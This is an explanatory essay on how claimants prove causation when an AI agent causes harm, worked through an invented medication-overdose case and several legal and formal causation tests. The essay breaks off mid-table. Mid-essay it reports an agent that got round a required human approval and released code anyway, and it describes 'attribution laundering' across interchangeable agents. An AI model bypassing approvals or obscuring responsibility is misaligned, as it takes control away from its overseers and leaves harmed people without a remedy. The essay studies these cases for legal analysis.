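# Proving causation when harm passes through an opaque AI model or autonomous agent

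## What a claimant must prove, and why AI makes it hard

A person harmed by someone else's conduct or product can sue for compensation in a civil court. To win, this person, the claimant, must normally prove what caused the harm. In an ordinary case, a witness can testify that the driver ran a red light, or an engineer can show that the brake cable had snapped. Causation is harder to prove when the harm passes through an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, reading sources and acting on the results. The agent's choices come largely from a machine-learning model that nobody can fully explain, and the records of what it did usually belong to the company the claimant wants to sue.

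An AI agent cannot be the defendant, because only people, companies and other legal persons can owe duties or pay damages. Courts look instead to whoever designed, deployed or used it, as a 2026 article in the Solicitors Journal explains. The same article found no judgment directly on harm by an AI agent, so much of the current thinking comes from two non-binding documents published that year. One is *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), in which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) summarised discussions among more than 20 members of the country's legal community. The other is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice backs the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it, according to a notice from the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors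 UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

### The home-care case

Consider an invented case. A home-care company, which looks after patients in their own homes, uses an agent to order their medicines. The home-care company is the deployer, the company that puts the agent to use. The agent runs on a model from another company, the model supplier. For one patient the agent takes six steps:

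1. It reads the patient's record.
2. It retrieves dosing guidance from the web.
3. It drafts an order.
4. It passes the draft to an automated check.
5. It places the order.
6. It writes a confirmation.

A run is a complete sequence of this kind, from instruction to outcome, and a log is the stored record of a run. In this run, the guidance was outdated, the check failed, the dose was ten times too high, and the patient was hurt.

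### The parts of the claim

The patient has to prove damage, a fault or defect, and a causal link between the fault or defect and the damage. Damage is easy to prove here because medical records will show the injury.

Whether a claimant must prove fault or a defect depends on the kind of claim. Negligence requires fault. According to IMDA, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a loss that can be proved and is not too remote. Product liability requires a defect instead of fault, so a careful manufacturer can still lose, but the claimant must still prove causation. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, according to a European Parliament summary, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. The kinds of claim available vary by country. The EU directive treats software as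 a product, whereas Singapore's product liability rules do not cover losses from AI.

The patient must prove that the company's fault or the product's defect caused the injury. Showing that the agent placed the harmful order is not enough. Suppose the patient proves that the deployer never tested its automated check. If a properly tested check would have let the same order through, the missing test did not cause the injury, and a negligence claim based on it fails however careless the deployer was.

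Courts split the causal question in two, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. A factual cause is something that made a difference to whether the harm occurred. Courts usually identify one with the but-for test, by asking whether the harm would have happened without the conduct or defect. Grozdanovski's *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* connects the test to David Hume's account of causation, on which a cause is a condition that appears necessary for its effect. Many things pass this test, including some that nobody would hold responsible for the harm. For example, there would have been no order if the patient had not signed up with this company, but nobody would hold the patient's decision to sign up responsible for the overdose.

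The second half of the inquiry narrows the list to legal causes, which are factual causes close and foreseeable enough for the law to attach liability to them. American lawyers call this limit "proximate cause" and English lawyers call it "remoteness". The deployer's decision to let an agent take doses from the open web is a plausible legal cause of a dosing injury, but the patient's signature is not. Courts still start with the but-for test, though it is hard to apply when several unpredictable steps contribute to one outcome.

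### Burden and standard of proof

Evidence about an accident is rarely complete, and two rules determine how a court deals with the gaps. The burden of proof determines who loses if a fact stays unproved. It normally lies on the claimant, so if the court cannot decide whether the outdated guidance made a difference, it will reject any claim that depends on that fact. The standard of proof determines how probable a fact must be before the court accepts it.

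That second rule differs between countries, at least officially. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a civil claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not. *The civil standard of proof* (Schweizer, 2013) cites Lord Denning's 1947 version, under which the claimant succeeds if the court can say "we think it more probable than not" and fails if the probabilities are equal. Many civil-law countries, whose private law rests on codes, require the judge to be fully convinced. Germany's Federal Supreme Court describes this as a degree of certainty that "silences doubt without completely excluding it". German and Swiss courts have never put a number on it, but scholars who do usually put it above 90%, and some go as high as 99.8%.

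If the evidence makes it 70% likely that the deployer's fault caused the overdose, the patient would win in a London court but, under the official doctrine, lose in a Berlin one.

Decision theory shows what the higher threshold implies. Let *A* be the loss from wrongly awarding damages, *R* the loss from wrongly refusing them, and *p* the probability that the claimant's account is true. An award has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*, and a refusal has an expected loss of *pR*. An award is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the common-law rule. On this reasoning, a threshold of 90% makes sense only if a wrong award is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal.

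Swiss judges do not seem to hold claimants to a standard of proof as high as the official one. Schweizer surveyed judges and judicial clerks in Switzerland, who named a high threshold when asked directly. But their estimates of the harm done by wrong decisions implied a threshold no different from the common-law one. When the study compared their stated conviction with their decisions, they had a 50% chance of granting the claim at a conviction of only 63%. An earlier study had put that figure at 70% for Israeli trial lawyers, although Israel officially applies the lower, common-law standard. This is survey evidence, and a claimant can hardly count on a judge departing from the official standard. Still, it suggests that the two traditions are closer than the doctrine implies.

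German law also relaxes the standard for some questions. Cross Channel Lawyers' *Standard of proof in German civil litigation* explains that courts decide the extent of a loss on something close to the balance of probabilities. They must still be fully convinced that the defendant injured the claimant at all, which is the disputed point in the home-care case.

Wright (2009), in *Proving Facts*, also thinks that lawyers overstate the gap, but for a different reason. On Wright's account, courts in both traditions need evidence that persuades them of what happened on the particular occasion, and a statistic alone is not enough, however high. This reading of the common law is disputed, since many lawyers take "more likely than not" to mean any probability above 50%. If Wright is correct, a laboratory test in which the model misread dosing tables 60% of the time would not, on its own, prove that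 it misread one for this patient.

### Three obstacles

IMDA's working group distinguished a problem of principle from a problem of evidence. Even a court with all the facts may struggle to decide which company to blame, and in many cases nobody can establish the facts at an acceptable cost. Three different obstacles make the facts hard to establish.

Nobody can read a model's reasons from its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. None of them is an instruction such as "use the dose on the retrieved page", so an expert who examines the home-care model's weights will not find a reason for the tenfold dose. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but IMDA warns that this text is itself a statistical output and may not accurately represent how the model reached its decision. A claimant could instead argue that the supplier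 trained the model badly, but there is no fixed standard for judging this, because no definitive number of examples counts as proper training.

Interpretability researchers try to explain models from the inside, but their findings can depend heavily on the analyst's choices. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a companion study in which an interpretability claim flipped for 73.2% of the pairs of analysis choices. Two competent experts could therefore examine the same model, make different but defensible choices, and give a court opposite answers. Proof that a company followed the safety rules does not explain the harmful output either. Grozdanovski argues that people in a dispute need that explanation, and that the EU's liability legislation is mostly suited to producing evidence about compliance.

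Long runs create a separate difficulty, which would remain even if every model were transparent. The home-care agent's web search could do harm only through what the agent later did with the page. Mahale writes that, in agents generally, a step with almost no direct effect on the outcome can have a large total effect because it changes what a later step does. A member of the Singapore group described a real incident that shows how the possible causes multiply. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's code, and the head of engineering was supposed to approve the change before it went live but was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way round the approval rule and released the fix anyway. One could blame the agent's workaround, the design of a rule that an agent could evade, or the decision to make a single absent person responsible for approvals.

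Each uncertain link in a causal chain also lowers the probability of the whole account. Suppose the patient's account needs three independent links: the page gave a wrong dose, the model copied it, and a working check would have stopped the order. If each is 80% likely, the whole account is about 51% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Judges do not usually multiply probabilities this way, but the calculation shows that an account can be barely above the common-law threshold, and far below the German one, even when each link is likely.

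Finally, the defendant holds the evidence. The EU directive acknowledges that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person", in a passage the National Law Review quotes. To learn which page the home-care agent retrieved, the patient must get the log from the defendant, which may reply that the log contains trade secrets. The difficulty is worse in many civil-law countries because, as Wright points out, parties there lack the extensive "discovery" procedures that American litigants use to make each other produce documents. A German patient may therefore have to meet a higher official standard of proof with fewer ways to get evidence.

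Distinguishing these obstacles matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A judge can order a company to hand over its log, but the order will not make the model's weights readable or recover inputs the company never recorded. The UK Legal Statement draws a similar distinction. As the barrister Mandagere (2026) summarises it in *You could be liable for not using AI*, causal uncertainty can come from the opacity of AI, or from a gap in the evidence because someone destroyed, tampered with or never gathered the material.

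Some lawyers doubt that any of this is new. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares causation in AI cases with medical malpractice, where it can be equally uncertain whether a treatment affected a patient's recovery, and concludes that existing law needs targeted refinements rather than an overhaul. In the Singapore group, some members expected courts to manage by developing the common law gradually, while others thought the difficulties of proof were exceptional. The malpractice comparison seems fair, but it does not show that the ordinary rules suffice. Schweizer lists causation in malpractice among the allegations so hard to prove that German and Swiss law make exceptions to the full-conviction standard for them.

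### What each side knows

After the overdose, the home-care patient knows what medicine arrived, what dose the label gave, what happened next and what the doctors found. The patient also knows the home-care company's name and may have the confirmation. The patient can't tell from these facts that the guidance was outdated or that the check failed, and may not know that an agent placed the order, let alone who supplied the model.

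The companies hold, or could have held, the rest:

- The deployer has the instructions it gave the agent, the settings and test results of the automated check, and any reports of earlier dosing errors. If it kept a log, it can also see what the agent read, what it drafted and what the check returned.
- The model supplier has the weights, the training data, its own safety tests and complaints from other customers. It can also say which version of the model was running that day.

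If the log stored only the web page's address, and the publisher has since corrected the guidance, nobody may be able to show what the agent read.

Legislators and courts have four main tools for dealing with this imbalance. Under a rebuttable presumption, once the claimant proves one fact, the court must accept another, such as the causal link, unless the defendant disproves it. Burden shifting means that the defendant, not the claimant, loses if a disputed fact stays unproved. A disclosure order compels a party to hand over evidence it holds. A logging duty requires companies to record what their systems do, before anyone knows whether a run will end in harm.

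## Factual cause in a chain of random steps

All four tools help a claimant prove a causal link, but none defines what counts as one. The usual starting point is the but-for test, which gives a clear answer in the home-care case on the facts given so far. The agent would have drafted the right dose if its guidance had been current, and a working check would have stopped the wrong dose. The outdated page and the failed check are therefore both but-for causes, and the court need not choose between them.

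Failures that combine an error with a missed chance to catch it may be common among agents. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) ran a group of language models on school arithmetic problems. Several "solvers" worked on each problem, and an "aggregator" combined their answers under fixed rules. A solver's mistake and the aggregator's breach of its rules jointly caused 138 of the 145 failures. Du and Chen planted the faults, so the proportion in ordinary use could differ.

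### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose the patient's record also contained a typing error that gave the same tenfold dose as the page. The agent read both, and either alone would have led it to place the same order. Correcting only one error would not have prevented the overdose, because the other would have remained. Under the but-for test, neither error was a cause, which cannot be right. Philosophers call it overdetermination when two causes are present and each is sufficient for the harm.

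Some tools that look for the faulty step in a failed run use a but-for test, so they have the same weakness. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) tried three corrected versions of one step at a time, and counted the step as responsible if any of them turned failure into success. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs this way. Overdetermination could explain some of the other failures, but so could poor replacements or information the agent never found. On three of the four benchmarks, *CausalFlow* predicted the outcome of each change without running the steps again, so most of its results were estimates of what would have happened. Du and Chen tried the one-step method on simulated robot accidents. When either of two commands was enough to cause the accident, it still happened after one was removed, so the method found no cause.

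Someone could also create overdetermination on purpose. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, describe "attribution laundering", in which a harmful act is spread over interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them changes almost nothing. They propose comparing the effect of removing all the agents together with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A gap between the two shows that the combination did the harm. For example, if either of two agents could do the harm alone, removing both prevents it with certainty, even though removing just one prevents nothing.

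In pre-emption, one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses the well-known example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, even though her rock broke the bottle.

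The same thing could happen to the home-care patient. Suppose a nurse had also mistakenly ordered the same tenfold dose by hand, and the pharmacy filled the agent's order and cancelled the nurse's as an exact duplicate. If the agent had ordered the right dose, the orders would have differed, the pharmacy would have filled both, and the nurse's order would have hurt the patient. The agent's error therefore fails the but-for test, even though the patient took the medicine the agent ordered.

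The but-for test has the opposite problem with omissions, where it finds too many causes. A check that never raised an alarm passes the test if an alarm would have stopped the order. So does a pharmacist who did not query the dose, or a relative who did not read the label. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) asks whether the inaction of 99 other doctors counts as a cause if one doctor's failure to treat a patient does.

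A court needs to know who was supposed to act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a closely parallel case, in which a coding agent relies on stale documentation and a later check misses the mistake. It argues that a checker should not be held responsible merely because it could have caught the error, if nobody had assigned it that job. If the home-care company built its check only to catch formatting errors, the check did not fail when it passed the dose. The relevant omission would be the company's failure to include a dose check.

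Du and Chen build this into their method by treating each required act that nobody performed as a possible cause. They tested it on 74 simulated incidents in which a machine struck a worker because nobody had issued a halt before maintenance. Their method identified the missing halt every time, whereas the one-step method always attributed the harm to the machine, which had followed its instructions. But the result depends heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but not the causal facts, the finding of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases.

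### The NESS test

The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test can handle overdetermination. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré first described it, and Wright developed it in detail. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) sets out Wright's version, which starts with a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm. A condition in that set was a cause if the others would not be enough without it.

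In the original home-care case, a sufficient set would be the outdated page, the agent's copying of the dose, the failed check and the patient's taking the medicine. Without either the page or the failed check, the remaining conditions do not produce an overdose, so both are causes, as they are under the but-for test. The two tests give different results when the record is also wrong. The page then belongs to one sufficient set and the typing error to another. Each is necessary within its own set and so counts as a cause, even though the other set would have done the same harm. Wright calls this "weak" necessity and the but-for requirement "strong" necessity.

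Pre-emption is harder. Halpern adapts an example of Wright's in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking look like a sufficient set, which would make Claire's poison a cause of a death by shooting. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking were already sufficient, since Pamela dies either way, and concludes that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient". The nurse's cancelled order raises the same problem, because a mistyped order and an open pharmacy seem sufficient for an overdose even though nobody took that medicine.

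Du and Chen avoid the problem by first discarding every command whose effect never reached the outcome. This removes the nurse's order before anyone considers what would have happened otherwise. They prove that the combined test gives the same answers as NESS for a class of accident models that includes all of their own scenarios. Lawyers can therefore probably keep NESS if they also trace which error physically reached the patient.

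### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl replaced the loose idea of sufficiency with an explicit causal model. The model lists variables, such as whether the page was outdated and whether the check failed, and gives an equation for how each depends on others. In the home-care case, there is an overdose if the page is outdated *and* the check fails. Under the 2015 version of the definition, X is a cause of the harm if three conditions hold:

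1. X and the harm both happened.
2. Changing X would remove the harm, if necessary while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. X includes nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

A but-for cause is the simple case in which nothing else needs to be held fixed, so the outdated page and the failed check both qualify as causes.

The second condition also deals with pre-emption. In the nurse example, the pharmacy did not deliver the nurse's order. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that the agent ordered the right dose, there is no overdose, so the agent's error was a cause. The nurse's slip was not a cause, because the agent's order would still hurt the patient if the slip were corrected, regardless of what else we hold fixed.

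Harm is overdetermined if the page and the patient's record were both wrong and correcting only one would not have prevented the harm. In that case, the 2015 version treats the two errors together as the cause and each error as *part* of it. The 2001 and 2005 versions count each error as a cause in its own right, because they allow one to suppose the other error was absent. Halpern says that parts of causes often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes, and a court could reasonably treat each error as a cause.

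A bigger concern for litigation is that the answer depends on the causal model. Halpern discusses a pollution case of Wright's in which 14 units of waste are enough to cause injury, one defendant discharged 15 units, and another discharged 13. Under the 2005 version, the smaller discharge is not a cause if the larger polluter could only discharge everything or nothing. It becomes a cause if that polluter could have discharged some amount in between, such as four units, because the 13 units would then have made the difference. Halpern considers this dependence a strength because it makes people argue about which model better describes the world. But two honest experts could apply the same definition to different models and give a court opposite answers.

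Researchers also disagree about how to define actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of variations on Pearl's approach, adds twelve more and recommends one of them. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the "right" one. All three Halpern-Pearl definitions count every but-for cause as a cause, so a court needs the finer definitions mainly when the but-for test gives an implausible answer.

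### When the agent's steps are random

The tests so far assume that each step has a definite result. A language model usually picks its words by a weighted random draw, so the same agent could read the same outdated page twice and order the right dose only once. We can then give only a probability that the overdose would have happened with a current page.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a precise form to the question. The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that the cause was present and the harm did occur:

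PN = P(no harm if the cause were absent | cause present, harm occurred)

Nobody can observe PN directly, because no single run happens both with and without the outdated page. Repeated runs could, however, supply two harm rates: *p1* with the suspected cause and *p0* without it. If the tester assigns the outdated page to runs at random, so that the groups do not differ systematically in anything else, PN must lie between two bounds:

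max(0, (*p1* − *p0*)/*p1*) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *p0*)/*p1*)

Suppose the check fails in every test run, as it did for the patient, and the overdose rate is 30% with the outdated page and 10% with a current one. Out of 100 runs, 30 would then end in an overdose with the outdated page and 10 with a current page, but the rates do not show how many runs are in both groups. If all 10 are also among the 30, a current page would have prevented the other 20 overdoses, and PN is 20/30, or 67%. If none of the 10 are among the 30, a current page would have prevented all 30, and PN is 100%.

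The table applies the formula to this example and three others. The last two columns show whether the rates alone would be enough to prove causation, first with the common-law threshold of 50% and then with the 90% threshold that scholars often associate with German and Swiss law.

| Harm rate with the cause | Harm rate without it | Range for PN | More than 50%? | At least 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
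| 30% | 10% | 67% to 100% | Yes | Not shown |
| 30% | 20% | 33% to 100% | Not shown | Not shown |
| 30% | 3% | 90% to 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | 60% | 33% to 44% | No | No |

With rates of 30% and 10%, the patient meets the "more likely than not" standard. Rates of 30% and 20% are not enough to show whether the standard is met, because PN could be well below 50% or as high as 100%. Because the patient bears the burden of proof, the patient then loses unless other evidence helps or a court relaxes the rules.

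The 67% example falls short of the 90% threshold, although it is slightly above the 63% that Schweizer's survey found in practice. To guarantee 90%, the suspected cause must multiply the harm rate by ten, as in the third row. A failed safeguard might meet that requirement more easily than a web page. If a working dose check would have cut overdoses from 30% of runs to 3%, the figures would support a claim based on the failed check even where they would not support one based on the page.

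Tian and Pearl show that if we also assume the suspected cause never prevents harm, the range narrows to a single number, and PN equals the lower bound. Rates of 30% and 20% would then give a PN of 33%, and the patient would lose under either standard. The assumption is plausible for most poisons but less obviously so for an agent, because a different page changes everything the model writes afterwards. Some runs that go wrong with the current page might have gone right with the outdated one.

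The share of runs that end safely with a current page is informative only in comparison with the share that end safely with the outdated page. A claimant might prefer the simpler argument that if 80% of runs with a current page end safely, this patient would have been 80% likely to be safe with one. But if the overdose rate were 20% with either page, 80% of runs with the current page would still end safely, and the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that an irrelevant page caused the overdose.

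### Doubling of risk

Courts have faced a similar problem in toxic harm cases. A chemical may make a disease more common, but some people would have developed it anyway, and there may be no medical test to identify whose disease the chemical caused. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required a relative risk above two, meaning exposure more than doubled the rate of the disease. The relative risk, RR, is *p1*/*p0*, and the lower bound on PN is 1 − 1/RR whenever RR is at least one. If the risk more than doubles, PN must exceed 50%, so the rule follows from the common-law standard as long as the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable.

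A relative risk below two does not mean that a claimant should lose. Rates of 30% and 20% give a relative risk of 1.5, and so do rates of 90% and 60%. Yet PN could be anywhere from 33% to 100% with the first pair of rates and cannot exceed 44% with the second. Treating two as a minimum makes sense only if one assumes that exposure never prevents the disease. Tian and Pearl complain that people who use such ratios rarely state their assumptions. They also cite 1989 work by the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, which showed that the probability of causation depends on how exposure produces disease, even when the groups are perfectly comparable.

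A ratio for the whole population can also mislead about the people who were actually exposed. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment that assigns the drug at random, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with it and 14 of every 1,000 die without it. The 2 extra deaths out of 16 give only a 12.5% chance that the drug caused a given death. Outside the experiment, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who did not take it. At the experiment's death rate without the drug, we would expect 28 deaths among these 2,000 people if nobody had taken it. The non-users account for all 28, so no user would have died without the drug, and it must have caused both users' deaths.

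Tian and Pearl chose these numbers for effect, but the lesson also applies to agents. A model supplier might show that outdated pages rarely matter across a broad set of test orders. But the patients for whom the agent retrieves such pages in ordinary use may differ from those in the test orders, perhaps because they take unusual medicines. An expert would need both the test results and records from ordinary use.

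Wright's objection to bare statistics also applies, since on that view even a tripled risk would not show what happened to this patient. Details of the individual run can help. Suppose the rates are 30% and 20%, but the log shows that the agent copied the outdated dose word for word and made no other mistake. The Halpern-Pearl definition allows us to hold fixed the absence of other mistakes, which makes the page a cause of the overdose even if the agent might have made a different mistake with a current page.

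Tian and Pearl themselves regard PN as too crude for harm that develops over several stages, and think the analysis must include the intermediate steps. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) supports this, since it finds that even partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the bounds on PN. For a run with six steps, a log showing how the dose passed from one step to the next may be more useful than repeating the run thousands of times.

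### Degrees of responsibility and human judgment

Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of how much each cause mattered, which a verdict of "cause" or "not a cause" does not show. The measure, called the degree of responsibility, is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the suspected cause made the difference. Halpern explains it with an election. In a 6–5 vote, each winning voter has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other votes would have to change first, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

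In the original home-care case, the outdated page and the failed check each have a degree of responsibility of 1. If the page and the patient's record were both wrong and either was enough, each has a degree of 1/2. These degrees need not add up to one, so a court could not use them as shares of the damages. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses another measure, the Shapley value, for groups of agents whose actions have random results. For each participant, it averages the difference that participant makes by joining, across every order in which the participants could join. Two equal causes get 1/2 each whether both were necessary or either was enough, so the Shapley value does not distinguish these two cases, while Chockler and Halpern's measure does.

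The choice of definition can greatly change the results. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) compares definitions in simulations of Goofspiel, a card game. The 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition often violated two properties that the researchers thought any definition should have. Correcting for this changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the method.

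Jurors and judges rely on common sense, but the evidence offers little hope of choosing between the measures by how well they match it. Halpern cites a 2010 experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility roughly as Chockler and Halpern's measure predicts. A later experiment suggested that people also consider how many different ways an action could become decisive. A 2026 study by Saxena and others compared several formal measures with human judgments. Sardianos and colleagues report that none of the measures matched consistently, so they would give a court the evidence and the measure and leave the verdict to people.

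People may also have a separate bias when they judge AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a person who gave an AI a harmless goal, which the AI then pursued by illegal means. They rated the AI as more of a cause of the outcome than the person, and blamed it more. That intuition could hurt a claimant, who can recover damages only from people and companies.

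## Whether an agent's own decision breaks the causal chain

Even if the home-care patient proves that the deployer's carelessness was a factual cause of the overdose, the deployer can deny that it was a legal cause. The law generally holds people liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Someone else's later act, which lawyers call an intervening act, can also relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability by breaking the chain of causation.

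Suppose a relative noticed that the dose was ten times too high and gave the patient the medicine anyway, hoping to inherit. The overdose would not have happened without the agent's order, so the order is still a but-for cause. But a court would probably blame the relative and not the company, because the relative knew of the danger and deliberately used it. A company might want to treat its agent like the relative, as a separate decision-maker whose choice replaces the company's conduct as the cause.

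### The defence, premise by premise

The company's argument has three premises:

1. The agent chose the harmful act, and nobody at the company did.
2. Nobody could have foreseen that choice.
3. A choice that nobody could have foreseen makes the company's earlier conduct too remote from the harm.

The agent is not another person who can take over the responsibility, even though nobody at the home-care company picked the dose. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that the law treats an AI system as property, and they compare it to an animal, whose victims sue the owner or keeper. The UK Legal Statement compares an autonomous AI to a child. In Mandagere's summary, a child's act does not usually break the chain, even when it is deliberate and voluntary. The comparison is imperfect because adults have less experience of what agents do with web pages than of what children do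 with matches.

A simpler reply is that the deployer needed a dose check because the agent might order a wrong dose. If the deployer carelessly left that check broken, a wrong order is a poor excuse because the deployer should have guarded against it.

The agent's lack of legal status also hurts the patient in one respect. An employer is normally vicariously liable for an employee's wrongs at work, meaning liable even if the employer did nothing wrong. Tom Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. The patient must therefore show that the company or its staff were careless, or that the company had a duty it could not hand over to others. Hospitals owe their patients such a duty, and a home-care company that takes charge of someone's medicines might too.

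Whether the agent's choice was foreseeable depends on how we describe it. Nobody could have predicted the exact route, in which the agent found one particular outdated page and copied its dose, and a check then failed. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that a developer cannot predict which error a model will make and that a user cannot predict an agent's path.

English courts usually ask whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, a wrong dose is a foreseeable result of letting an agent order medicines using guidance from the open web.

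This approach also has limits, because almost everything is foreseeable if the kind of harm is defined as broadly as "a mistake by an AI". If the home-care agent had cancelled the patient's electricity contract to save money, and the patient had fallen in the dark, the deployer would have a much better defence, although the patient could ask why an agent that orders medicines had access to the electricity account.

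The exact route can also matter earlier in the case, when the court decides whether the company was at fault. According to Mandagere, a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict. The home-care patient could persuade a court that overdoses were foreseeable and still lose against the model supplier, because no reasonable programmer would have anticipated this particular fault. A product liability claim, where the law allows one, avoids this problem because it does not require fault.

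Companies use agents because they want a system that picks its own steps, and they know they cannot list those steps in advance. This weakens the last premise, that an unforeseen choice makes the company's conduct too remote. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the UK experts, contrary to the defence, concluded that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously.

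### California's AB 316

California has removed part of the defence by statute. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity", which a court uses to divide responsibility by percentage.

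The Senate added these exceptions late, on 2 September 2025, to clarify what defendants could still present, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of *AB 316* (2025). The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *AB 316* (2025).

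The Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI. Its one example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

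Under AB 316, a California home-care company could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose the dose. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the overdose, that even a working check would have let the order through, or that the model supplier was partly to blame. The patient would still have to prove every element of the claim.

Courts may find the boundary hard to enforce, because evidence that the agent behaved unpredictably supports both the forbidden argument that the agent acted on its own and the permitted argument that the harm was unforeseeable. Yao reads the statute as excluding autonomy only as a standalone defence, which seems the natural reading.

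### The UK and Singapore documents

English law has no equivalent ban, so a company may still argue that its agent acted on its own. The UK Legal Statement treats this argument separately from misuse by a bad actor. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable for such misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they should have prevented the misuse. They "could be liable", however, for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafters, calls such liability "likely".

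The result also depends on the company's role. Whittaker reports that careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is mostly unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The home-care company would therefore be easier to hold liable than the model supplier, unless the supplier had reason to expect that customers would use its model to order medicines.

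California and England may treat the home-care case similarly, even though only England lets the defendant plead the agent's autonomy. That plea will probably fail if the harm was foreseeable, and a Californian defendant can still dispute foreseeability. In both places, the parties are likely to argue mainly about how broadly the court should describe the harm.

Singapore's IMDA paper offers no comparable rule. The law firm Jones Walker describes it as a map of the problem that prescribes no single answer. The paper discusses how to distribute responsibility among developers, tool and platform providers, deployers, users and others after an agent causes harm. This is less useful to a patient who wants to know whether a claim will succeed, but it suits cases in which several companies contributed to the harm.

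### Two scholarly proposals

Mukherjee and Chang would use an agent's design and operation as evidence about the people behind it. A court would treat the agent's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety measures as a proxy for the standard of care. It would then graph how people, companies and AI systems affected one another, and use the graph to divide culpability among the people and companies. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the machine to the human choices that shaped it, without making the machine a legal person.

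In October 2023, a Cruise driverless car dragged a trapped pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. The car's sensors had tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and started a pre-programmed manoeuvre. There was no driver to blame, but people had designed a manoeuvre that did not adequately allow for someone trapped underneath. In the home-care case, a court could similarly ask whether the designers made the agent favour completing orders over raising queries, and whether anything in the system would have stopped a tenfold increase.

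But an agent's features may not reflect anyone's state of mind. Training can give a model tendencies that nobody chose, and an agent might predict a harm that no employee considered. A court that treated these tendencies and predictions as the company's intent or foresight would assume what the claimant has to prove. Mukherjee and Chang reply that training shapes AI behaviour around human patterns of decision-making. That may explain why agents resemble people in general, but it does not show what the company intended. Safety measures are better evidence because people decide whether to build them, but ordinary negligence law already considers those decisions.

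Yao instead asks how the person and the AI were working together at the harmful step, and applies the rule for the most similar relationship between people.

| Relationship at the harmful step | Existing rule | Who would be liable |
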